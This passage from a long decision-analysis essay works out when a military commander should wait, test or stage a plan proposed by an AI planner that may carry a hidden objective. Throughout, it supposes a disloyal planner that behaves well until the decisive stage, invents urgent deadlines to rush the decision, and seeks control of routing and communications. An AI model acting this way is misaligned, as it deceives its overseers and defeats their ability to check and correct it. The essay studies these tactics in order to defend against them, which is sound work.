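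If the better probe result applied to a real planner, it would provide most of the value of perfect information. With the ordinary chat audit, waiting is only slightly better than executing now at the assumed false-alarm rate, f. If f were above 7.6 percent, the commander should execute now. With the best tool, waiting remains better until f reaches 19.4 percent. Nobody has measured f for these audits, so the staff should try the audits on AI systems they have good reason to trust before relying on the results.

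Even a good further test may add nothing. Suppose the staff use both the better probe and the best audit tool, and the two tests' errors are independent. If the probe is clean but the audit raises an alarm, the credence is 5.9 percent, and the commander still executes the plan. If the probe raises an alarm but the audit is clean, the credence is 42 percent, and the commander still refuses. The audit never changes the decision, so the wait is worth 80.2 with or without it.

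But suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the hidden objective is inactive during the interview, in which case the probe cannot detect it. The probe's detection rate falls to 48.5 percent, and the wait is worth 59.8 with the probe alone. If the audit raises an alarm after a clean probe, the credence now rises to 35 percent, which is enough to stop the plan. With both tests, the wait is worth 70.7. The less certain the staff are that their best test works on this planner, the more they gain from adding a test that would fail for a different reason.

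## Estimating what delay costs

Every value of waiting calculated so far assumes that a three-day delay preserves 90 percent of the plan's benefit and that the enemy does no other harm in the meantime. The officers who track the enemy and their own forces would need to estimate both effects. There seem to be no published measurements of how fast military opportunities decay, so the loss rates below are invented. A staff would replace them with its own.

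### How opportunities are lost

A plan loses value if its target moves, the enemy adapts or reinforces, word of the plan leaks, or the commander's own forces tire. At worst, these losses reduce the gain from the plan to zero. The enemy may also strike first, which can leave the commander worse off than if nobody had proposed the plan.

During a delay, troops in forward positions use up food, fuel and sleep at a rate a logistics officer can forecast, but a target may disappear all at once. On 7 March 2016, US forces struck a large formation of al-Shabaab fighters in Somalia and killed more than 150 people. *Just Strike* (Huntsman, 2018), a master's thesis on when a commander may strike first in self-defence, adds hypothetical details to this case. In this version, the commander expects the fighters to split into small teams, after which he could no longer protect his own side. He loses very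 little by waiting while the fighters are still together, but he loses the whole opportunity once they split up.

Some opportunities end on a known date. The economist Helen Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, gives oil leases and patents as examples, and a tide or a forecast storm works in much the same way for an army. She contrasts these with an opportunity that a rival may take, which ends on a date that nobody knows in advance and that may depend on what the holder does. A daily rate of loss suits this second kind. When the date is known, the surviving share d stays near 100 percent until that date and then falls to zero, so an average daily rate would be misleading.

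The staff also need to know when the commander must decide, which is earlier than when the opportunity disappears. Huntsman imagines a ship in the Arctic with a slow leak. It will not sink for two days, but the voyage back to port takes two days, so the crew must turn round within the hour. If strikes have to land by Friday and the forces need two days to prepare, the commander has until Wednesday to decide. Huntsman accepts enemy action, anticipated action and operational constraints as reasons why time may be running out, but not bureaucratic ones. The staff should reschedule a meeting, for example, rather than begin a plan on Thursday only because a senior officer is travelling on Friday.

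### Turning daily losses into a surviving share

If a plan loses a steady fraction r of its remaining benefit each day, the share that survives t days is:

d = (1 − r)ᵗ

In the example, 90 percent remains after three days, which is a loss of about 3.5 percent a day. At that rate, 78 percent would remain after a week.

It is easier to estimate each cause of loss separately and multiply the surviving shares. Surprise needs a slightly different formula, because what grows with time is the chance that the enemy has found out. A model of computer networks protected by decoys, in *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach*, sets the attacker's chance of correctly identifying the real machines after time t at:

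1 − e^(−κt)

Here κ is the rate at which the attacker learns. If κ is 0.02 a day, the enemy has a 5.8 percent chance of discovering the plan within three days. If discovery would halve the plan's benefit, the expected loss is 2.9 percent of that benefit. The formula is an assumption of the model, and it makes discovery equally likely each day while the plan remains secret, but for a military plan the daily risk probably rises as more units receive their orders. In the model, the defender can also reset the attacker's knowledge by rearranging the decoys, so a staff may be able to recover some lost surprise.

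| Cause of loss | Invented rate | Share left after 3 days | Share left after 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supply hubs move | 1% chance a day of losing the whole benefit | 97.0% | 93.2% |
| The enemy reinforces | 1% of the benefit a day | 97.0% | 93.2% |
| Surprise leaks | κ of 0.02 a day; discovery halves the benefit | 97.1% | 93.5% |
| The commander's own forces tire | 0.5% of the benefit a day | 98.5% | 96.6% |
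| All four together | | 90.0% | 78.4% |

Multiplying the shares assumes that the causes are independent, but a leak might cause the enemy to move the hubs. If two events each have a 3 percent chance of ruining the plan, 94.1 percent of the benefit survives when they are independent and 97 percent when they always happen together. A staff that treats linked losses as independent will therefore overestimate how much benefit is lost by waiting.

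The value of waiting also depends on whether the commander can see the loss. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the whole opportunity disappears during the wait, and that everyone would notice. The average surviving share is still 90 percent, but if the opportunity disappeared, the commander would cancel the plan and so avoid the risk of a disloyal planner. Without any tests, waiting is then worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, compared with 40.5 if the benefit shrinks gradually.

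When delay erodes the possible gain gradually, the possible loss stays at 900. At a credence of 5 percent and with no new evidence, the plan stops being worth executing when d falls below 47 percent. If d falls by 3.5 percent a day, that takes about three weeks.

### Adding the risk of an enemy first strike

The staff need a separate term for an enemy attack during the wait, because an attack does more than reduce the plan's benefit. If q is the chance of such an attack and K is the loss it would cause, the staff subtract q × K from the value of waiting. Suppose the enemy has a 5 percent chance of striking first during the three days, or about 1.7 percent a day, and the attack would cause a loss of 400. The value of waiting then falls by 20, while the value of executing now stays at 50.

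| Test | Value of waiting, no enemy strike | Value with a 5% chance of losing 400 | Highest chance of a strike at which waiting still wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 85.5 | 65.5 | 8.9% |
| 94% detection, 3% false alarms | 80.2 | 60.2 | 7.6% |
| 58% detection, 3% false alarms | 64.0 | 44.0 | 3.5% |
| 35.5% detection, 3% false alarms | 53.9 | 33.9 | 1.0% |

The commander should therefore wait for the 94 percent test but not for the 58 percent test. The last column is probably the most useful to an intelligence officer, who may be able to say whether the chance of an enemy attack is above or below 1 percent but would find it very hard to say whether it is 4 or 6 percent.

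A weaker test can be better if it is faster. Suppose the staff could finish the 58 percent test in one day. About 96.5 percent of the benefit would remain, and the enemy would have a 1.7 percent chance of striking first. The wait would be worth 63.3, slightly more than the 60.2 from three days with the 94 percent test. If there were no risk of an enemy attack, the longer test would be worth more, at 80.2 compared with 70.1.

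q × K should include only the risk that waiting adds. If the enemy would still have a 2 percent chance of making the same attack after the commander executed the plan, waiting adds only 3 of the 5 percentage points, and the expected loss from delay is 12 rather than 20. If the commander would otherwise refuse the plan, the baseline is the risk after refusing, which may be just as high as the risk while waiting.

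The simple subtraction also assumes that the plan survives an enemy attack. If an attack would ruin it, the value of waiting for the 94 percent test is 0.95 × 80.2 − 20 = 56.2. If the staff has already included this possibility in d, it should not count it again.

The historical record is a reason not to set q too high in peacetime. Huntsman cites Dan Reiter's 1995 study of wars between states since 1816, whose title includes the words "preemptive wars almost never happen". That finding is much less reassuring during a war, when the enemy is already fighting.

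### How rivalry reduces the value of waiting

Treating q as a fixed number, like the chance of rain, leaves out the enemy's reasoning. Economists who study "option games" combine the option to delay with game theory, because one firm's delay changes what a rival should do.

In *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value of Technology Investments*, Smit and Trigeorgis start with a firm that holds the only licence to make a new product. Building the plant costs $80 million. The project is worth $100 million today and next year will be worth either $180 million or $60 million. Investing now brings a net gain of $20 million, while the option to wait a year and build only if demand is strong is worth $37 million, so the firm should wait.

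They then give the same opportunity to two firms. If both wait, they share the 37, and if both invest at once, they share the 20. If only one invests, it takes the whole 20 and the other gets nothing. One firm's results are:

| | Rival waits | Rival invests now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 18.5 | 0 |
| Firm invests now | 20 | 10 |

Investing now is better whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same payoffs. Both firms therefore invest and get 10 each, although each would have got 18.5 if both had waited. Smit and Trigeorgis call this a "panic equilibrium". The firms could escape it by cooperating, for instance in a joint venture, but enemies in wartime can rarely rely on each other's promises to hold back.

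Weeds calculated how the loss grows with the advantage of going first. In her model, two research projects cost 100 each and would only break even on average if started now, so all of their value comes from being able to wait. Together they are worth 40 to a single firm that controls both. If two rivals hold one each, one of them invests early and the combined value falls to 12. It drops to 5 and then to 1 as faster innovation increases the advantage of being first. If the loser would forfeit everything immediately, the option to wait would be worth nothing, and a firm should invest whenever the expected profit is positive.

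But waiting can keep much of its value even when firms compete. When Weeds raised the annual volatility of the projects' value from 25 to 35 percent, a single firm's value rose to 51 and two rivals' combined value was 47. Both rivals had so much to gain from waiting that neither rushed. A firm may also hold back for fear that its rival will respond quickly. Weeds compares this to a long-distance race, in which the runners stay together until near the end because anyone who sprints early will make the others speed up.

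The effect of greater uncertainty carries over poorly to the military example. The firms in Weeds's model are uncertain about the same thing, so both gain by waiting to learn more. The enemy has no reason to wait for tests of the commander's planner, and it might attack sooner if it learned that the commander had doubts.

The cost of delay also depends on how the enemy responds to the way the commander waits. Forces that sit in attack positions for three days may convince the enemy that it has to strike first. Suppose a less visible wait would reduce the chance of an enemy attack from 5 to 2 percent. The expected loss would fall from 20 to 8, and waiting for the 58 percent test would be worth 56.0 instead of 44.0, more than executing now. The staff should therefore estimate q, the chance of an enemy attack, for a particular way of waiting.

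Going second can also be an advantage. Weeds notes that a firm may learn from a rival that enters a market first. An enemy that attacks may reveal its positions and leave its defences, so K should be the loss minus whatever the commander gains by exploiting this exposure.

### Waiting for evidence before a preventive attack

Political scientists have modelled a similar decision, in which a state suspects that another is building nuclear weapons and must choose between attacking and waiting for better evidence. In Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), the weapons programme has two stages. In each period, the watching state may receive intelligence that shows which stage the programme has reached. The state attacks if the programme has reached the second stage, and can relax for a while if the programme is still in the first. If no intelligence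 arrives, the state becomes more suspicious and may eventually attack without knowing which stage the programme has reached. Bas and Coe call an attack on a programme still in its first stage a "mistaken war".

The growth in suspicion follows from the chance ε (epsilon) that the programme completes the first stage in any period, and the chance λ (lambda) that it then completes the second. After i periods without intelligence:

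Odds that the programme is in the second stage = ε × (α + α² + … + αⁱ), where α = (1 − λ)/(1 − ε)

With invented values of 20 percent for ε and 10 percent for λ, the probability is 18 percent after one silent period, 59 percent after five and 80 percent after ten.

The watcher weighs this growing risk against the losses a war would bring and the chance that new intelligence will make an attack unnecessary. It waits less if nuclear weapons would shift the balance of power further, or if war would bring smaller losses. Better monitoring generally makes it wait longer and reduces the risk of a mistaken war, because useful news is more likely to arrive. But Bas and Coe find that better monitoring may also encourage the spread of nuclear weapons, since a watcher who learns that a programme is still in its first stage gives the programme more time.

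The historical record loosely fits the model's prediction that preventive attacks are more likely when a nuclear programme seems close to success. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, such attacks occurred in about 6 percent of peacetime cases in which intelligence put success less than four years away, and in 1.9 percent of cases in which it seemed further off. Even programmes that seemed close to success were usually not attacked. Bas and Coe had to rely mainly on American intelligence estimates, even where the likely attacker was another country.

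Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that if a stronger state could clearly see a weaker one investing in arms, the threat of attack would deter the investment and peace would last. But if the investment might stay hidden, the weaker state may try to present its new weapons as an accomplished fact. The stronger state knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence, and its target may turn out to have had no weapons programme.

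Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to Kocher's summary in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Iraq had no nuclear programme but the Bush administration believed that it did. The example fits the model only if officials were unsure and attacked because they would not accept the risk. If they were certain, the war was a factual mistake, and we can learn less from it about decisions under uncertainty.

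In these models, as in the commander's problem, imperfect evidence produces two kinds of error, and the prospect of better evidence is a reason to wait. But the models concern doubts about the target of the attack, so evidence of guilt is a reason to attack. The commander doubts the planner that recommends the attack, and evidence that it is disloyal is a reason not to attack.

The consequences of error therefore differ too. A false alarm about a weapons programme can start a war against a state that posed no such threat, while a false alarm about the planner makes the commander give up a plan worth 90. In Bas and Coe's model, the danger also grows while the watcher waits, because the programme advances. The planner's loyalty does not change during the wait, so three days without evidence should leave the credence at 5 percent, provided nobody gives the planner more authority in the meantime.

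The two problems can occur together. If an AI planner recommended a preventive strike and also estimated that the enemy programme was nearly complete, the commander would have to doubt both the target and the planner. Evidence against the planner would also weaken the case against the target.

### When holding back is the irreversible choice

An enemy may use the three days to finish a fortified line or capture a city, and the commander may never be able to reverse that. Waiting can therefore be less safe than it seems, even though the commander can still attack later. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the blockade left the Soviet crews free to keep working at the missile sites.

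Environmental economists have studied choices in which both acting and waiting are irreversible. A government that orders power stations to install expensive filters cannot recover the money if the pollution proves harmless. If it waits, it may be unable to remove the pollution. Pindyck, in *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy*, calls the unrecoverable spending a sunk cost and the lasting damage avoided by acting a sunk benefit. Pommeret and Prieur, in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, describe the two as having opposite effects on timing, since sunk costs favour delay and sunk benefits favour acting early.

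Whether the irreversibility of acting or of waiting matters more depends on the case. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, writes that the economic irreversibility of acting is often larger. For climate policy, though, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that under realistic assumptions the irreversibility of emissions usually outweighs the benefit of waiting to learn more. It adds that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden change favour early action. The commander's problem is similar, so the staff in the example should compare how quickly the tests produce results with how quickly the enemy can do permanent harm.

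Greater uncertainty can favor either acting at once or waiting. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr studied a pollutant that accumulates unpredictably. They found no simple rule when the uncertainty was small, but when it was large enough, they found that the government should cut emissions at once. They contrast this with Pindyck's earlier result that greater uncertainty about the cost of the damage was a reason to delay.

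Saphores and Carr also identify cases in which the option to delay has no value. In one, pollution is already falling, so waiting reduces the benefit of a clean-up without making it cheaper, and the government should act now or never. A commander who expects no new evidence to arrive during a delay is in much the same position.

In *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, Sims and Finnoff (2014) argue that when both irreversibilities are present, policy depends on two thresholds, one environmental and one economic. A staff could likewise mark the last moment when the operation can be called off and the last moment when the enemy's gain can be prevented. The four questions the staff ask about each step of the plan also apply to doing nothing.

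Delay can also reduce the value of the next-best plan, which the example sets at 0. Suppose that plan loses 40 over the three days. With the 94 percent test, the commander would refuse after an alarm, which has a 7.6 percent chance of occurring, so the value of waiting falls only from 80.2 to 77.2. The effect on the commander's standards is larger. Because refusal is now worth −40, executing the plan is better at any credence below 13.1 percent, up from 9.1 percent. The commander would accept a less trustworthy planner only because the alternatives had become worse. Keeping the next-best plan ready during the wait prevents this.

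### Deadlines supplied by the planner

An AI planner with a hidden objective gains if the commander acts before the tests are finished, so it could exaggerate how quickly the opportunity is being lost. Officers will still be tempted to ask it how long the opportunity will last, because it may have more information about the enemy's movements than anyone on the staff. If the plan is opaque, they may have no easy way to check the answer.

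A claim of urgency is therefore evidence about the planner as well as about the enemy. Suppose planners with a hidden objective say that the commander must act at once 80 percent of the time, and loyal planners do so 40 percent of the time. These figures are illustrative, because there seems to be no data on how often AI planners claim urgency. By Bayes' theorem, the claim raises the commander's credence to:

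(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) = 0.04 / 0.42, or about 9.5 percent

The expected value of executing now then falls from 50 to about 5 (0.905 × 100 − 0.095 × 900). Before the claim, waiting for the 94 percent test was better than executing immediately if at least 57 percent of the plan's benefit would survive the delay. After the claim, only 11 percent needs to survive, leaving aside any enemy first strike. The planner's warning is a reason to expect less of the opportunity to survive, but it also makes executing now much less attractive.

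All of this depends on the ratio between the two rates. Kocher points out that Iran would describe its nuclear programme as peaceful whether or not that was true, so an observer learns very little when it does. A disloyal planner that knew about the calculation might avoid claiming urgency, or understate it if delay suited its purpose.

The staff can learn more by checking whether the deadline is real. If reconnaissance confirms that the enemy is about to move its hubs, a loyal planner would almost certainly have given the same warning, so the warning should hardly change the staff's credence that the planner is disloyal. If nobody can find a basis for the deadline, the warning is much more suspicious. Suppose that when no deadline exists, disloyal planners invent one 70 percent of the time and loyal planners mistakenly report one 10 percent of the time. An unfounded deadline would then raise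 the credence from 5 to 27 percent, and executing the plan now would be worth about −169.

To make this check, the staff need information that does not come through the planner. Reconnaissance crews can watch the hubs, forecasters can estimate when the weather will change, and unit commanders can report how tired their troops are. It would help to collect these estimates before anyone sees the planner's figure, which might otherwise influence them. If the planner's software already controls supplies, the staff should also check whether it is causing the shortage it reports.

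A Soviet officer faced a similar problem on 26 September 1983, when satellite-based detectors indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. In Huntsman's partly hypothetical version, waiting for ground radar to confirm the attack would leave too little time to launch a response. The reason to act and the deadline therefore both came from the same warning system. The real officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not report that an attack was in progress. He had been trained to expect a massive attack rather than a handful of missiles, which gave him a way to judge the warning without relying on the satellites.

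The planner may be untrustworthy even if its deadline is real. A planner that compares thousands of possible plans could choose one whose opportunity really will close before the staff can finish their tests. Reconnaissance would then confirm the deadline, but not show why the planner chose that plan. The staff can ask for the best version of the plan that would still work after a three-day wait, and have people outside the planning system estimate how much less it would achieve. If the slower version is nearly as good, the deadline came from the choice of plan, and the commander would lose little by waiting.

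## Carrying out part of the plan in order to learn

The commander can also choose staged execution, which means carrying out part of the plan and deciding on the rest after seeing what happens. The case for waiting has so far assumed that evidence arrives at the same rate whether or not the operation has begun. If some evidence comes only from acting, a commander who waits for it learns nothing and still loses part of the opportunity.

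### When only action produces the evidence

Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, independently raised the same objection to Arrow and Fisher, that developing land may be the only way to find out what it is worth. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, gives the example of oil under a wilderness. Somebody has to develop part of the wilderness to learn how much oil there is, so the prospect of learning is a reason to begin.

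In *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann accepted that development can itself provide information. They called this "dependent learning", and used "independent learning" for information that comes from a separate activity. But they doubted that dependent learning was common. Exploratory wells off California can show whether there is enough oil to sell. Most disputes over wild land, however, are about the value of what development would destroy, such as a medicinal plant, and an owner can learn that value while waiting.

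They also asked how much development it takes to learn anything. Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, reveals the whole truth. The owner could then develop a token amount and leave the rest of the land alone until the results came in. If a larger development reveals more, the best amount to develop first depends on how quickly the information gained from each addition shrinks.

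The commander has doubts of both kinds. A first strike would help to show whether the enemy's supply hubs are as vulnerable as the plan assumes, so that doubt is like the question about oil. The doubt about whether the planner has a hidden objective is more like the question about the plant, since the staff can run audits and probes without attacking anyone. However, tests at headquarters could miss an objective that becomes active only in a live operation, and acting may be the only way to find it.

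Holding back can also produce evidence. Graham-Tomasi notes that people often learn more about a natural resource by conserving it. Similarly, the staff could learn about the planner by telling it that the attack is on hold and seeing whether it helps them use the time or tries to get the decision reversed.

### How large the first step should be

*Information and the concept of option value* notes that some conclusions of the two-period model change when the choice is no longer all or nothing. They still hold if each further tenth of the land developed adds as much benefit as the last, because developing all or none of it is then always best. Otherwise, developing part of the land can be best. Graham-Tomasi explains that in an all-or-nothing choice, the quasi-option value is both the gain from using the new information and the tax on development that would lead an owner who ignored that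 information to the right decision. The two amounts can differ when the owner can choose how much to develop. A staff therefore cannot work out the best size of a first stage from the 45 in the worked example and has to value each possible first stage separately.

Economists have modelled how large a first step society should take in adopting AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about the risks over time, and finds that adoption should be gradual. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that only real use reveals harm, and that the chance of a warning equals the share of AI adopted.

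If society can reverse the adoption, Gans's assumption favours adopting quickly, sometimes even at an expected loss in the first period. Suppose an AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 15 percent chance of also doing damage of 9 in each. Full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 1.35 = −0.35 in the first period. By the second, society knows whether the AI does damage and keeps it only if it doesn't, which has an expected value of 0.85. The expected total is +0.5, so adoption is worthwhile.

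If society cannot reverse the adoption, a larger first step makes a warning more likely but leaves less to save when it comes. When the first step commits a share x of the whole, the value of learning is proportional to:

x × (1 − x)

A first stage adds the most value when x, its share of the plan's risk, is one half. In the worked example, the expected loss from a disloyal planner is 45, so a first stage with a tenth of the plan's risk would add 45 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 4, to the value of executing now. A first stage with half the risk would add about 11.

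Small trials look better in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They recommend that a regulator either allow an AI's release or require a trial on a limited group of users, and then decide between general release and withdrawal. (They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real case of such a trial.) In their model, the chance of learning something is:

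(x/κ)^α

Here κ (kappa) is the trial size that is certain to produce information, and α (alpha) is a number below 1. A lower α means that the first few users reveal more. If only the full plan gives certainty (κ = 1) and α is 0.3, a first stage with a tenth of the risk has a 50 percent chance of exposing the problem. The best first stage would then carry α/(1 + α) of the risk, or about 23 percent.

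Neither model includes an AI that hides the harm it will do. In Gans's model, a first period without visible harm is always a reason to expect less harm later. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the harm observed early equals the long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero. An AI with a hidden objective would deliberately keep early harm low, so both models are more useful for assessing the risk of honest error than the risk of disloyalty.

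### Firms that pilot an AI system before committing to it

A first stage may be worthwhile even if it reveals nothing about the planner. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. AI will improve by an uncertain amount, and a system installed today will benefit from only part of that improvement. The pilot earns nothing directly, but the firm learns from it how to use AI well. Running the pilot is better than waiting if it adds more to the expected value of the later decision than it costs.

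In one of Tewari's illustrative cases, installation costs 2 and a system installed today would capture 20 percent of later progress. The pilot is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014, and installing the system now is worth −0.098. If the system captured 80 percent of later progress, installing it now would be worth 0.358 and would be the best choice.

The firm in Tewari's model learns nothing from its pilot. It finds out how far AI has advanced whether or not it runs one, and it knows beforehand how much skill the pilot will build. The model therefore leaves out information that only action can produce, which is what Miller and Lad asked about. It also treats competition as a fixed deduction from the value of delay, so rivals don't react to what the firm does. The figures come from chosen inputs, not from data on real firms. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI.

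The military counterpart of this skill would be officers who have learned to run the example's supply routes without the planner's software. They would be useful whether or not the planner was loyal. Tewari also advises firms to decide in advance which observable result will lead to full deployment and which will end the pilot, since otherwise the pilot may just keep costing money. A commander needs the same rule before stage one begins, because once troops are moving, there is pressure to continue.

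### Choosing a first stage

A good first stage is easy to reverse, useful under other plans too, and likely to turn out differently if the planner is disloyal than if it is loyal. Common military moves often meet the first two conditions but not the third.

Reconnaissance is the simplest way of acting in order to learn. On the last night of 1943, two British soldiers swam ashore in Normandy to collect sand, because the invasion's planners feared that the beaches might not bear the weight of vehicles. The samples provided information about the beach, but not about the motives of anyone who wanted to land there. The staff can learn about an AI planner from reconnaissance if they record its predictions before the scouts leave and compare them with what the scouts find. A few wrong predictions would suggest honest error, but mistakes that all made the same step look necessary, such as giving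 the planner's software control of the routing, would be more worrying.

Dispersal means spreading aircraft, ships or supplies over more sites so that one attack cannot destroy them all. The commander can reverse it fairly quickly, and it helps under almost any plan. It gives the commander no evidence about the planner's loyalty, but it can make waiting safer. The risk of an enemy first strike reduced the value of waiting for the 58 percent audit from 64 to 44. If dispersal halved the loss from such a strike, waiting would be worth 54, more than the 50 from executing now.

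Some moves keep several plans open. In November 1864, Sherman marched out of Atlanta in two wings that threatened both Macon and Augusta. The Confederates had to guard both cities, and Sherman went on to Savannah without having to take either. Graham-Tomasi defines one choice as preserving more options than another if it leaves at least as many choices open afterwards.

A larger first step can leave more options open than a smaller one. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, consider a firm that must buy its machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. Buying few machines leaves the firm freer to adjust its output if workers can easily replace machines, but buying many leaves it freer if they can't. Similarly, moving fuel and bridging equipment to a road junction may give a commander more choices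 than leaving them in the depot, even though it is a bigger step.

It is harder to find a first stage that would go differently under a disloyal planner, because the steps that are safest for the commander also give the planner the least reason to misbehave. Suppose a disloyal planner could get a tenth of what it wants by misbehaving in stage one, but would certainly be caught. If it behaved and the commander went on to stage two, it would get everything. It does better to behave as long as it thinks the commander has more than a 10 percent chance of going on. A disloyal planner that expects stage two will therefore usually behave in stage one.

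The staff can look for preparations that the hidden objective requires early. For example, if the planner needs its own communication links in place before the decisive stage, it may have to set them up while people can still notice. A record of the planner's messages, kept on equipment it does not control, would help the staff catch this.

The commander can test the plan's unexplained requirement that the planner's software control the routing. In stage one, the software could route some convoys while experienced officers route similar ones. If the officers' convoys do just as well, the requirement looks unnecessary, and the commander can refuse that part of the plan. This test works even if the planner behaves perfectly during stage one, because some of the evidence comes from convoys it does not control. But better results from the software would not show that the planner is loyal, since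 a disloyal planner could also be very good at routing.

Whether stage one would also help under other plans matters less when the planner is probably loyal. If there is a 5 percent chance that the planner is disloyal, and stage one has a 50 percent chance of exposing a disloyal planner, the commander would fall back on the staff's next-best plan only 2.5 percent of the time. If stage one would make that plan worth 20 more, the improvement adds just 0.5 to the value of staging. The improvement adds more when the planner is more likely to be disloyal, because the commander is more likely to need the other plan.

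### Limiting how much an AI's advice can affect

A decision-maker can also limit the damage without learning anything about the AI. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a medical decision-maker who does not know whether an AI adviser wants to help or harm. The decision-maker knows what fraction of patients need a treatment and chooses which further facts about them to give the AI. The AI then reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment, and the decision-maker treats any group in which at least half the patients need it according to the report. A necessary treatment is worth +1 and an unnecessary one −1.

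Suppose 25 percent of patients need treatment, and the AI receives only a fact that separates 1 percent of patients from the rest. A hostile AI can then cause wrong treatment decisions for at most 1 percent of patients. It cannot get the larger group treated, because it would have to report that at least half of that group needed treatment, which would contradict the known 25 percent. A helpful AI can do correspondingly little good. Giving the AI facts that single out more patients raises the best possible result and lowers the worst by the same amount.

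The limit can fail when the known fraction is close to one half, and the problem begins above one third. If 50 percent of patients need treatment, a hostile AI can direct the treatment to either the 1 percent or the 99 percent. If 40 percent need treatment and the AI receives a fact that identifies exactly those patients, a helpful AI reports this, and the result is +0.4. A hostile AI reports that nobody in that group needs treatment but that two thirds of the other 60 percent do. The total is still 40 percent, so the decision-maker cannot detect the lie and treats the 60 percent, none of whom need it, for a result of −0.6.

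How much influence to allow the AI depends on the probability that it is hostile. If 40 percent of patients need treatment, a decision-maker who cares about the average outcome should give the AI full scope when that probability is below one third. Between one third and one half, the decision-maker should give it a fact that singles out only 20 percent of patients, and above one half, nothing. But if fewer than a third of patients need treatment, or more than two thirds, the best choice switches directly from full trust to none as the probability passes one half.

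Because there is no middle range, staging is better than executing everything at once only if something learned in stage one can change the decision about stage two. Limiting the plan's influence is not enough by itself. If the commander carried out a tenth of the example's plan and then stopped for good, and both the gain and the loss shrank to a tenth, the result would be worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, compared with 50 for the whole plan.

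Patients also differ from the parts of a military plan. Mistreating one patient does not harm the others, so treating only 1 percent of patients limits the harm to 1 percent of the possible total. But 1 percent of a plan's orders could contain most of its danger if those orders gave the planner's software control of communications. The decision-maker also knows how many patients need treatment, which restricts what a hostile AI can plausibly report. A military staff has no such figure for an original plan. To cap the loss, the staff would have to limit what the software can physically do, for example by connecting it to a single supply route.

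### The worked example in two stages

Suppose the staff find a first stage that carries a tenth of the possible loss, 90 out of 900, and causes no delay. If the planner is disloyal, stage one exposes it half the time, and the commander cancels the rest. A loyal planner never raises an alarm, and its plan still yields the full 100. With the credence at 5 percent, staging is worth:

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 900) = 95 − 24.75 = 70.25

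If a disloyal planner behaves well until the decisive stage, stage one never exposes it. The commander then continues and suffers the full loss whenever the planner is disloyal, so staging is worth 95 − 45 = 50, the same as executing the whole plan now.

More generally, if stage one carries a share k of the possible loss and exposes a disloyal planner with probability s:

Value of staging = 50 + 45 × s × (1 − k)

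| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Execute everything now | 50 |
| Execute in stages, planner behaves until the decisive stage | 50 |
| Wait three days for a weak test (35.5% detection, 3% false alarms) | 53.9 |
| Execute in stages, stage one exposes a disloyal planner half the time | 70.25 |
| Wait three days for a strong test (94% detection, 3% false alarms) | 80.2 |

Staging is better than waiting for the weak test if stage one would expose a disloyal planner more than about 10 percent of the time, and better than waiting for the strong test if it would do so more than about 75 percent of the time. A stage that always exposed a disloyal planner would be worth 90.5, compared with 85.5 for waiting for perfect information, because avoiding the delay more than makes up for the loss of 90 in the rare bad case. Such a stage is unlikely to exist for a planner that knows what the staff are looking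 for.

The enemy's actions can change how the options in the table rank. If the risk of a first strike is the same as before, waiting for the strong test is worth only 60.2, so staging with a 50 percent chance of exposure becomes the best choice. But stage one may also warn the enemy. Suppose a loyal plan gains 10 in stage one, and the warning reduces the gain from the rest of the plan from 90 to 81. Staging is then worth 61.7 if it exposes a disloyal planner half the time. If it never does, staging is worth about 41.5, which is less than executing the whole plan at once.

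Staging can also make the plan acceptable to a more suspicious commander. If stage one exposes a disloyal planner half the time, the commander should refuse only when their credence that the planner is disloyal exceeds 16.8 percent, up from 10 percent. The commander should accept this higher limit only with good reason to believe the 50 percent figure. If a disloyal planner instead behaves until the decisive stage, staging at a credence of 15 percent is worth −50.

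An uneventful first stage is just as easy to misread. If disloyal planners reveal themselves in the first stage half the time, an uneventful one lowers the credence that the planners are disloyal from 5 to 2.6 percent. If they always wait for the decisive stage, the credence stays at 5 percent.

The staff can test the planner while they carry out stage one. If stage one takes three days anyway, running the strong test during that time adds no delay. When the test is the only source of evidence, and stage one brings a tenth of the gain and a tenth of the possible loss, the combination is worth about 85.5, as much as a three-day wait for perfect information. In the example, the reserves could start moving while experienced officers keep control of the routing and other staff test the planner. The order reassigning those officers would have to wait for the test result.

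## Testing the answer against doubtful probabilities

The worked example assumes a credence of 5 percent and a loss of 900, and nobody can measure either figure well. Officers who disagree about a figure can work out how much it would have to change before the commander should choose differently. Sometimes it would have to change so much that their disagreement does not affect the decision.

### The credences at which the decision changes

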